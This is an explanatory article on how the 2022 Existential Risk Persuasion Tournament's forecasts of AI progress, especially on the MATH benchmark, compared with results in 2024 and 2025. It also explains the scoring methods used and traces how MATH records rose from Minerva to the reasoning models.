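# How the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI benchmark forecasts compared with 2024 and 2025 results

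## The 2022 tournament and its questions about AI benchmarks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a forecasting competition that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, asked 169 participants about threats to humanity from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts in subjects related to those threats.

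The tournament became known mostly for its long-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published with the first results in July 2023, the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on the risk from AI.

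Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 for decades, which is part of why the tournament also asked dozens of nearer-term questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the first scored questions, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote that it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions goes along with any particular view of the long-term ones. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, added a more practical aim when he talked to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that policy debates already rest on unstated guesses about how large existential risks are, and that published probabilities at least give people something definite to disagree with.

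Four of the nearer-term questions concerned the speed of AI progress. Three asked how well AI systems would score on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, and the fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answers to all four are now known.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions, most of them geopolitical and most looking between a month and a year ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers,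 won. Its organisers called their best performers superforecasters, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out that they chose them solely by their rank at the end of a forecasting season, which lasted about nine months and covered more than 100 questions.

FRI recruited superforecasters for the 2022 tournament with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological risk questions with FRI, a superforecaster was either someone Mellers and colleagues had labeled as one in a 2015 study or a top performer in one of the company's later short-run tournaments.

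So the superforecaster title is evidence of skill at questions with a fairly close horizon, mostly about politics and world events. Neither FRI nor Williams claims more than that, and Williams calls it an open question whether the skill carries over to longer horizons. A question about 2024, asked in autumn 2022, is not very far beyond the horizons on which superforecasters had proved themselves. But a season of questions about elections and border clashes offers little practice in judging how quickly a machine-learning system will improve.

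FRI recruited the experts differently, by advertising and by approaching organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled the cases on which they disagreed. The resulting group included specialists in AI, biology and nuclear weapons, as well as generalists who study existential risk as a whole. On a question about AI, "domain expert" therefore means one of the AI specialists, and a published figure that covers only them can differ from one that covers all the experts.

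Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most other superforecasters, wrote afterwards that he had not noticed anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. His account, which appears at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, is one man's impression, and he says he came across only a small fraction of the 169 participants. But it fits FRI's recruitment, which favoured people who had thought about catastrophe over people who train models for a living.

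That recruiting also brought in many experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement that counts the dangers of advanced AI among its main concerns. About 42% of the experts reported having been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures that a reader took from the full working paper and posted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement. FRI thinks its experts were probably more concerned about catastrophe than a sample from an ordinary professional conference would have been. Williams sets out this view for the biologists, and something similar likely holds for the AI specialists. People concerned about AI plausibly also tend to expect fast progress, though the tournament did not set out to establish this. If they do, these experts may have expected faster progress than AI researchers in general did in 2022.

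Published accounts differ on the size of the two groups. Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, part of the same series of forum posts, reverses the figures ("XPT" is the Forecasting Research Institute's abbreviation for the tournament). Williams's version must be right, because she reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start of the tournament, which a group of 80 could not have done. The institute's post on AI risk also gives 80 superforecasters, but a table in it shows 88 answering the questions. The same table includes about 30 AI specialists, a more useful number to keep in mind than either total.

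### Four stages, and what the forecasters earned

The tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, making forecasts and writing out their reasons. FRI then grouped superforecasters and experts into separate teams. In the third stage the two groups met and argued, and in the fourth everyone settled on final forecasts. FRI usually publishes each group's median forecast from this last stage.

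Much of the arguing took place in writing. Each team kept a shared wiki for recording the strongest argument for its median forecast, plausible reasons to go higher or lower, and the main points on which members still disagreed. These wikis are the best record of why people forecast what they did, although some participants contributed far more than others.

Several participants described the experience in comments under the announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and it sounds laborious. One had noted that a single forecast about pandemics took around 90 minutes. The same person recalled usually waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details, and never feeling any connection to a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another suspected that written comment threads were the wrong place for such complicated disagreements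 and had wanted to set up calls instead. Whatever the cause, few people changed their minds, even among the most active. FRI had hoped that the groups would learn from each other, but the final forecasts come close to showing what each group would have thought anyway.

FRI paid participants for accuracy and for persuasion. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for long-range questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast and allows payment within months. People who are good at predicting other people's opinions may not be good at predicting the world, and FRI presented the method as something it was testing. The persuasion payments went to participants who wrote convincing rationales, and the design was meant to reward only arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

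The benchmark questions didn't need the workaround, because their answers would be public within a few years. FRI later scored the forecasts against those answers.

Despite the financial incentives, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, by one reader's account of the working paper. Williams's figures are similar. The number of biologists fell from 14 in the first survey to 7 in the last, and the number of superforecasters fell from 89 to 73. Attrition on that scale could distort a comparison between early and late forecasts. Williams's main findings on biological risk held when she looked only at people who had completed both surveys. For the AI questions, the more basic worry is that losing half of a small group of experts leaves very few people.

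Participants could not revise their forecasts after 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and GPT-4 the following March, so the participants made their forecasts before most of the public had used a large language model.

### What the AI questions asked

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which researchers score AI systems. Because the questions stay the same, scores from different years are at least roughly comparable. The state of the art is the best score that any system has reached by a given date, so it can rise or stand still but cannot fall. If the best system today gets 50% of the answers right and a new one gets 45%, the state of the art is still 50%. It rises only when somebody builds a better system, runs it on the benchmark and publishes the result, so it can lag behind what existing systems could achieve.

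Forecasts of a benchmark record have convenient limits, because the record can't fall below the latest known score or exceed a perfect one. Forecasters have to estimate how far it will rise between the two by a given date. This is difficult because records on AI benchmarks tend to rise in jumps, when a laboratory releases a larger model or someone finds a better way of prompting an existing one.

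MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a definite final answer that a program can check. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. QuALITY tests reading comprehension by giving the system a text of several thousand words and asking multiple-choice questions that a reader who only skims will often get wrong. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students rather than a benchmark of this kind, and its six new problems each year require full written proofs.

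Participants forecast a score for each of the three benchmarks, but for the Olympiad they forecast the year in which an AI would first win gold. For both kinds of question they gave five values. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that these ranged from one the participant thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The values show both a forecaster's best guess and how surprised they would be by a different result.

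### The questions that have resolved

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a first scoring of the tournament, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then 38 of the tournament's 172 forecast items had resolved, meaning that events had settled them under rules FRI wrote in advance. Many questions asked about the same quantity at several dates, such as 2024, 2030 and 2050, and each date counted as a separate item. The 38 resolved items cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The next large batch is due to resolve in 2030.

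The Olympiad question got onto the list differently from the benchmark questions. A question about a score on a fixed date resolves on that date whether the score is high or low, but a question about the year of a first gold medal resolves only when an AI wins one. If no system had won by the summer of 2025, the question would still be open, and forecasts of a long wait would not yet have counted for or against the people who made them. An early resolution can count only against forecasters who expected the event late. This makes the question weaker as a fourth independent sign of how the forecasters did on AI, though it does not make their miss any smaller.

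Only some questions were compulsory (three of the 14 on biological risk, for instance), and participants chose which others to forecast, so only some of the 169 answered each question. When FRI's staff compared the tournament's forecasts of spending on AI training with a model from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, they found so few AI specialists among the respondents that they pooled all the experts who had answered. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* therefore counts generalists and people from other fields as "experts", and only about two-thirds of the experts in its figures specialized in AI or studied existential risk in general. With a few dozen respondents at most on the specialists' side, two or three people with unusual views can shift the median noticeably.

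## How a forecast of a benchmark score is marked

Each participant gave five scores for each benchmark question, and FRI had to compare them with the single score that AI systems had reached a few years later. It had to do this for groups as well as for individuals. Several choices in this comparison affect how bad a forecast looks.

The five scores are the forecaster's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The 50th is the median, the score that the forecaster thinks the record is equally likely to land above or below.

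### From five numbers to a probability

Suppose a forecaster, Anna, gives 62, 70, 78 and 88 as her 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for the record score on a benchmark, and the record turns out to be 85. The crudest way to mark her forecast is to compare the record with her median of 70, which gives an error of 15 points.

That ignores most of Anna's forecast, which allowed for scores well above 70. A fair mark should take account of how much probability she gave those scores. The usual method joins the percentiles into a curve that gives, for every possible score, the chance that the record will fall at or below it. Anna's 75th percentile is 78 and her 95th is 88, so she put 20% of her probability between those scores. Linear interpolation spreads that 20% evenly over the ten points. The result, 85, is seven-tenths of the way from 78 to 88, which puts it at her 89th percentile (75 +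 0.7 × 20). That leaves an 11% chance of a score of 85 or higher, which is called her tail probability.

Linear interpolation is one way to draw the curve. A bell curve that passes through Anna's median and 75th percentile gives about 10%, so the choice hardly matters for her. It matters more when the result falls outside the range a forecaster named. Ben, another invented forecaster, names 68, 72, 76 and 82, so 85 is above his 95th percentile. A straight line from 82 to a perfect score of 100 gives him a tail probability of about 4%, while a bell curve gives him 1.4%. Ben's four numbers don't determine which curve to use.

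FRI reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which is less than the 5% that lies beyond a forecaster's outermost percentile. If FRI read the 2.3% off a single curve for the group, it depends partly on how FRI drew the end of the curve, so readers probably shouldn't make much of the difference between 2% and 4%.

### From one forecaster to a group

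A group's forecast can be calculated in more than one way. One method takes the median of the forecasters' 25th percentiles, the median of their 50th percentiles and so on, and reads the group's tail probability off the combined curve. Another calculates each forecaster's tail probability and then averages them.

A third invented forecaster, Chloe, expected fast progress and named 76, 84, 90 and 96, which gives about a 46% chance of a score of 85 or more. If FRI combined the three forecasts by taking the median at each percentile, the group's curve would run through 68, 72, 78 and 88 and give an 11% chance, the same as Anna's. The average of the three individual probabilities is 20%. If Chloe had raised all her percentiles until she gave a 90% chance, the average would have been 35%, but the median curve would still have given 11%.

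The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) usually publishes group medians, and *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which tests language models as forecasters, uses a simple median of human forecasts as one of its yardsticks. Medians keep one or two eccentric participants from distorting a group's forecast, which is useful with about 30 AI specialists, but they also hide a minority that forecast accurately. FRI did not say in its summary of the scoring whether the probabilities it published for AI came from a median curve or from individual probabilities.

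### What "probability assigned to the achieved outcome" means

The same summary also does not define what it means to assign a probability to the "achieved outcome", though most discussion of the results relies on this phrase. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute says that domain experts "assigned" 43.5% to the achieved outcome on QuALITY and superforecasters 20.1%. This could mean the chance of a score at least as high as the real one (the tail probability). It could also mean the chance of a score within some band around the real one, since the chance of hitting any exact score to a decimal place is close to zero.

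What counts as a good mark differs greatly between the two readings. Under the tail reading, a forecaster whose median was exactly right gets 50%, and a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. Under the band reading, the best possible mark depends on the width of the band. With a five-point band around the result, Anna would have got about 16% if her median of 70 had been exactly right, and 10% with the result at 85.

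The figures are much more likely to be tail probabilities than probabilities for a band. A group with a spread like Anna's would need a band about 14 points wide, centred on its own median, to put 43.5% in it, and it would be odd for FRI to call that "the achieved outcome". FRI also described the superforecasters as more pessimistic because their probabilities were lower. That makes sense for tail probabilities, but with a band, a forecaster could get a low figure by expecting either too much progress or too little. On the Olympiad question, where forecasters named a year, the corresponding figure would be the chance of a gold medal in 2025 or earlier.

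The published percentages are best compared with 50%, which would place the result at the group's median. A figure of 25% places it at the 75th percentile. Forecasters should expect a result that high one time in four, so on its own it would be a fairly ordinary miss. A figure of 2.3% would be much more surprising, because they should expect a result that high only about one time in 43.

Tail probability has a serious defect as a measure of accuracy because it rewards overestimates. A forecaster who was certain of a perfect score on every benchmark would get a tail probability of 100% every time. A milder case occurred on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. For one of the dates in Metaculus' *MATH SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art), half of the pooled probability lay between about 71% and 80%, with a median of 76.3%. The actual record was 69.6%, so the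 median was nearly seven points too high, but the forecast's tail probability was above 75%. On the tournament's four AI questions, both groups' forecasts were too low, so a higher tail probability does mean that a group gave more probability to a result at least as high as the actual one. The measure would be misleading on the climate questions, where forecasters had expected too much.

### Brier, logarithmic and percentile scores

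Forecasting researchers prefer proper scores, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Tail probability rewards certainty that a benchmark result will be perfect, but a proper score would penalize that certainty heavily whenever the record result fell short.

The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It applies to yes-or-no questions. The score is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If somebody had asked Anna in 2022 whether the record would reach 85, her 11% would have scored (1 − 0.11)², or 0.79. Ben's 4% would have scored 0.92, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The threshold has to be fixed before the result is known, because picking 85 afterwards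 to match the result brings back the defect of the tail probability.

Averaged over many questions, the Brier score reflects two skills, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Resolution, a word also used for the settling of a question, here means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who answers 30% to every question, in a set where 30% of the events occur, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Their average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and they could improve it only by distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones. Four questions about AI are far too few to measure calibration, particularly as faster progress in language models could push all four results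 the same way.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Using natural logarithms, Anna gets −2.2 for her 11% and Ben −3.2 for his 4%. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Had Ben given the event 0.4% instead of 4%, his Brier score would have worsened only from 0.92 to 0.99, while his logarithmic score would have dropped from −3.2 to −5.5. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. People who think the worst forecasting failures are the events people dismissed will prefer the logarithmic score, but one bad answer can outweigh a hundred good ones under it, and those who worry about that will prefer the Brier score.

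For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the logarithmic score uses the steepness of the forecaster's curve at the result, often compared with a flat forecast that treats every score from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The flat forecast puts 1% of probability on each point. Anna puts 2% on each point around 85, so she scores the logarithm of 2, or 0.7. Ben puts less than 0.3% on each point there and scores about −1.3. Anna therefore beat the flat forecast despite missing by 15 points, but Ben did not.

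*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* uses a score of this kind. Forecasts on AI questions had an average score of 0.70 when the questions closed, and about 70% of them scored above zero. The average for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about quantities was 2.17. The gap suggests that the AI questions were hard, but the comparison is loose because a score measured against a flat forecast also depends on how wide a range of answers the question allowed.

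The quantile score, which is a proper score, marks percentiles directly, without a curve. For each percentile, the penalty is the distance between the forecaster's value and the result, multiplied by the percentile as a fraction if the result was higher than the value, or by one minus that fraction if it was lower. Anna's 75th percentile of 78 was seven points below the result, so its penalty is 7 × 0.75, or 5.25. Her 95th percentile of 88 was three points above, so its penalty is 3 × 0.05, or 0.15. The score is the sum of the penalties, and lower is better. Anna's score on these four percentiles is slightly better than Ben's, so the error in points is the only mark on which Ben does better.

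| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles | 62, 70, 78, 88 | 68, 72, 76, 82 |
| Error of the median | 15 points | 13 points |
| Probability of 85 or more | 11% | 4% |
| Brier score for "85 or more" (lower is better) | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Logarithmic score for "85 or more" (higher is better) | −2.2 | −3.2 |
| Quantile score (lower is better) | 18.7 | 20.4 |

Ben's median was closer, but he was too sure of it. If the record had been 77, his confidence would have given him a better quantile score than Anna's, 5.8 against 8.1. Comparing two groups by their medians alone can therefore give a different result from comparing them by probability, and neither comparison shows which group forecast better in general.

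### Accuracy in standard deviations

The 38 resolved items came in different units. The tournament's median superforecaster was off by $3 on the price of a kilogram of green hydrogen, which can't be added to an error of 15 points on a benchmark. FRI reported accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around their average. This usually means taking each forecaster's score on a question, subtracting the average score of all forecasters on it, and dividing by the standard deviation. A forecaster who is one standard deviation better than average on hydrogen and one worse on MATH is then average across the two.

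If scores follow a bell curve, standard deviations can be converted into percentiles. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, and compared this to the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which on the same assumption would move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The institute did not find this difference statistically significant.

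FRI does not specify in its summary whether these figures are based on Brier, logarithmic or other scores. Whichever it used, standardised scores compare people with each other, so if everybody underestimates a benchmark by 30 points, everybody comes out close to average on it. Superforecasters and experts could therefore have nearly equal scores even if both were badly wrong about AI. Standardising can also exaggerate trivial differences on questions about rare events that didn't happen. If nearly all participants gave such an event a 1% to 3% chance, their scores are almost identical, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it makes the differences look large. FRI may have corrected for this, but it does not mention doing so in its summary.

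### Which deadline the benchmark forecasts had

A forecast for a given date must be compared with the record as it stood on that date. Accounts of the scoring differ on the date for the three benchmark questions (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), giving the end of 2024, mid-2025 or June 2025. FRI's summary gives 2024 for the climate results but no date for the benchmarks.

"Mid-2025" refers to the point by which all 38 items had resolved, including the Olympiad question that July. It is not necessarily the deadline for any benchmark question.

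The tournament's design supports using the end of 2024 as the cut-off. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and at least one other AI question in the tournament, quoted in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, asked for values by the end of those years. Similar questions outside the tournament used the same cut-off. Metaculus' *Question Answering on Long Texts by 2025* asked for the best score on QuALITY's hard questions by 1 January 2025. Barnett (2021), in *AI Performance on MATH Dataset before 2025*, asked the equivalent for MATH, and that question resolved at 94.8%.

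The tournament may have asked about scores on 30 June, as the forecasting company Hypermind did. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted the record scores on MATH and MMLU as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning researcher who commissioned those forecasts, marked the tournament's participants alongside Hypermind's in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, after 30 June 2023 had passed. That would be simple if the tournament had used the same dates, but he could also have estimated a 2023 value from forecasts for later years.

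The three benchmarks may have had different deadlines. Hypermind's set included MATH and MMLU but not QuALITY, so the first two could have had June deadlines and QuALITY one at the end of 2024. This is a guess based on neighbouring questions, and only the tournament's wording could confirm it.

The choice of deadline determines which AI systems count. A deadline of 30 June 2024 would exclude OpenAI's o1 models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, and the first of which came out that September. A deadline at the end of 2024 includes o1 but excludes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3, released the following month. A deadline of 30 June 2025 includes all of them. It also extends the forecasting period from 26 months to 32, because participants could not change their forecasts after October 2022.

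According to Metaculus, the record on MATH rose from 69.6% in June 2023 to 94.8% at the end of 2024, an average of 1.4 points a month. At that rate it would rise more than eight points in six months, though after 2024 there were only about five points left to gain. Google published a score of 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day Hypermind's first forecasts resolved, and even a one-day delay in publication would have made the forecasters look far better. Since a record can only rise, comparing forecasts for the end of 2024 with scores from the middle of 2025 will make the forecasters look at least as wrong as they were, and probably more so.

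## The MATH benchmark: competition mathematics problems

MATH tests whether a system can solve the kind of problems that US school mathematics teams train for. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 competition problems and set 5,000 aside for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from pre-algebra to number theory, and each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Level 1 is about as hard as the first questions of a middle-school contest. Level 5 includes problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for students who did well in an earlier round.

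In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the system must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours. A program compares the system's final answer with the correct one, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. It ignores the working, so a system can get full credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and none for good reasoning with a slip in the last line. Guessing rarely helps, because the problems are not multiple choice.

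For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and his co-authors gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The sample is small, but a score of 90% evidently takes a very good mathematician, at least under time pressure.

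The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without the exercises, scored 5.2%. Models did worse when they had to write out their working before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had, assuming that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of parameters is multiplied by a fixed factor. They concluded that larger versions of existing models would not be enough and that strong results would need new algorithms.

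### Minerva's jump to 50%

Google took fifteen months to pass 40%, with a model of 62 billion parameters. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) introduced the Minerva models, the largest of which scored 50.3%. The best previously published score was 6.9%, from 2021.

Google researchers built Minerva by further training PaLM, the company's general-purpose language model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Ordinary data cleaning tends to strip mathematical notation from such text, so they processed the pages in a way that kept the formulas. They also prompted Minerva with four worked examples so that it wrote out its steps before answering. Having models write out their steps first had lowered scores in 2021.

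Finally, Minerva used voting. Its largest version attempted each problem 64 times, and the most common final answer counted as its answer. This helps because wrong attempts seldom produce the same answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right on only 30% of its attempts, and its wrong attempts are spread over a dozen different answers. A single attempt will usually fail, but the right answer will almost always win the vote.

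| Size of model | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The extra training accounted for most of the improvement, and model size helped much more than it had in 2021. The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters was calculated correctly for models trained in one particular way, but it stopped applying when Google changed the training method. A tournament forecaster who looked for informed opinion on MATH in 2022 would have found its creators arguing that progress would be hard.

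Minerva ran without a calculator or any other tool, although by 2022 other researchers were having models write short programs to solve MATH problems and running them on a computer. Lewkowycz and colleagues thought an earlier test of an OpenAI model, which used only 90 of the problems, was too different from their own to compare directly. They tested the same model under Minerva's conditions, and it got 19.1%. The "best score on MATH" therefore depended on which problems a laboratory used and what help it allowed, even before the tournament had properly started.

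### Did the forecasters take Minerva into account?

Google published Minerva's result at the end of June 2022, so participants had four months to notice it before their forecasts became final. Their baseline would have been 50% if they knew of it, but only 7%, the old record, if they didn't.

One forecaster outside the tournament had made the prediction *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, with a rule against calculators. A reader asked how Minerva had changed the odds of this happening by 2026 or 2030. The forecaster had updated "significantly", but wanted to see how Minerva did on the hardest problems before deciding how impressive it was. This was sensible, because a model could score 50% by solving nearly all the easy problems and few of the hard ones, and the remaining half would then be much harder.

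The published reasoning from the tournament itself is less specific. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the arguments that teams recorded about when advanced AI would arrive. Some teams pointed to impressive language models and to progress that had been faster than predicted. Others thought this relied too heavily on the recent past, or doubted that making models bigger would keep working. Both views would have shaped a forecast for MATH, but the teams were writing about questions that run to 2050 and 2100, and their arguments don't show how much weight anyone gave to one result from Google.

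The forecasts are probably better evidence of what the forecasters knew. The superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the actual result, which was above 90%. If they had believed the record was 7%, that would have been a very bold forecast, allowing nearly one chance in ten of a rise of more than 80 points within about two and a half years. It looks cautious but normal if they knew the record was 50%. Most of the forecasters had therefore probably heard of Minerva but underestimated how quickly models would solve the remaining half of the problems.

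### How the record rose from 50% to 98%

After 2022, laboratories reported MATH scores under quite different conditions, so plotting them as a single line would make them look more comparable than they are.

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers reported a score of 78.2% with a system built on GPT-4. They had trained a second model to check solutions step by step, and it picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. To get enough training data, they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested the system on the remaining 500. Other laboratories later adopted those 500 problems as a separate benchmark, usually called MATH-500.

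The smaller test takes less compute to run, but its scores are noisier. For a system that gets about 95% of the problems right, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to the choice of problems) is about one percentage point with 500 problems and 0.3 with 5,000. A laboratory that trains a model on the 4,500 reassigned problems also can't fairly test it on the original 5,000, so scores on the full set and on the subset became hard to compare.

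OpenAI's researchers also tried plain voting in place of the checking model, and this gave 69.6%. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* resolved at exactly that figure for June 2023, which suggests that the voting result counted for the question and the 78.2% did not. If so, the same experiment gives two defensible figures for the mid-2023 record, almost nine points apart.

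Tools also raised scores. In August 2023, less than a year after the tournament closed, another group reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run Python code and use the results to check its answers.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 with extra mathematics training | 6.9% | Full test set, no tools |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | Full test set, vote over 64 attempts, no tools |
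| May 2023 | OpenAI research system based on GPT-4 | 78.2% (69.6% by voting) | 500 problems, 1,860 attempts, no tools |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 with a Python interpreter | 84.3% | Tools allowed |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, version specialised for mathematics | 91.1% | Best of 256 attempts, no tools |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 94.8% | Long reasoning, no tools |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 500 problems, long reasoning, no tools |
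| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | About 98% | 500 problems, long reasoning, no tools |

Before the autumn of 2024, the highest scores came from systems that made dozens or hundreds of attempts at each problem and then chose among them. Later models did much of this work within a single long answer, in which they could detect a failed approach and try another. OpenAI published o1's score of 94.8% in September 2024, and Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at the same value at the end of the year.

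Most of the rise came before o1. The record rose 41 points from Minerva to the specialised Gemini, and another seven from Gemini to the models of April 2025. The tournament's forecasters would therefore have been wrong about MATH even without reasoning models.

### How far the forecasts fell short

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that domain experts gave the outcome on MATH a 21.4% probability and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. If these are tail probabilities, the result fell at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 91st percentile of the superforecasters'. On this question alone, the result was unremarkable given the experts' forecast and moderately surprising given the superforecasters'.

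FRI's summary gives these probabilities for MATH but no medians. A record can't fall, so no forecaster who knew about Minerva should have given a median below 50.3%. Such a forecaster's median could therefore miss the December 2024 figure of 94.8% by at most 44.5 points. A median of 70% would have been about 25 points too low.

This calculation assumes that FRI read its probabilities off a single curve for each group and that the result was 94.8%. If that result was at the experts' 79th percentile, it was just above their 75th percentile and further below their 95th, which can't exceed 100%. If we draw straight lines between the percentiles, their 75th percentile is 93.7% or higher. This would mean that in October 2022 the typical expert believed AI had at least a one-in-four chance of reaching about 94% on MATH. The same calculation puts the superforecasters' 75th percentile at 76% or higher.

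That is remarkably optimistic for a group of experts when the record was 50%. It seems more likely that FRI averaged the individual forecasters' probabilities, or did something close to it, and that a minority who expected very fast progress raised the average. If nine in ten superforecasters had given the result a 4% chance and the tenth had given it 57%, the average would have been 9.3%. A lower resolved value would reduce the implied optimism only slightly, because at Gemini's 91.1% the experts' 75th percentile would still have to be at least 89%.

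If a minority did raise the experts' average to 21.4% and the superforecasters' to 9.3%, the typical participant in either group was further from the result than the group's average. The experts' average may also depend on very few people. Hadshar reports that only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's questions about advanced AI and nine answered another, compared with roughly 30 superforecasters for each. If nine specialists answered the MATH question, one of them moving from 10% to 60% would have raised the group's average by more than five points, nearly half of the twelve-point gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

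The disagreement over the question's deadline matters little when the error is measured in percentage points. The record was 91.1% in mid-2024, 94.8% at the end of that year and about 98% by mid-2025, so a forecast of 70% was too low by about 21, 25 or 28 points. Any of these is a large error for a forecast made about two years ahead.

Forecasters who extended the recent trend would have overestimated progress instead, because a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 scores reaches 100% before the end of 2023. Progress slowed as scores approached 100%, as it generally does on benchmarks, but much later than the typical participant seems to have expected.

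The same ceiling applies to longer-range forecasts. AI systems had exceeded any median forecast for 2030 below 94.8% by the end of 2024, and any below about 98% by the spring of 2025. They passed a 2030 forecast of 85% in May 2024, or in 2023 if a system with tools had by then scored slightly above 84.3%.

### MATH since 2025

MATH is now saturated. The best systems fail about ten of the 500 problems in the smaller test, so a one-point difference between two laboratories' scores may not show which model is better at mathematics. Scores may also be inflated by contamination, which occurs when test problems appear in a model's training data. MATH's problems come from old competitions and are on a public website with their solutions, so some of the later gains may come from memorization. That would weaken MATH as evidence of mathematical ability, but it wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate,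 because the tournament asked for the best score, whether or not the system had memorized answers.

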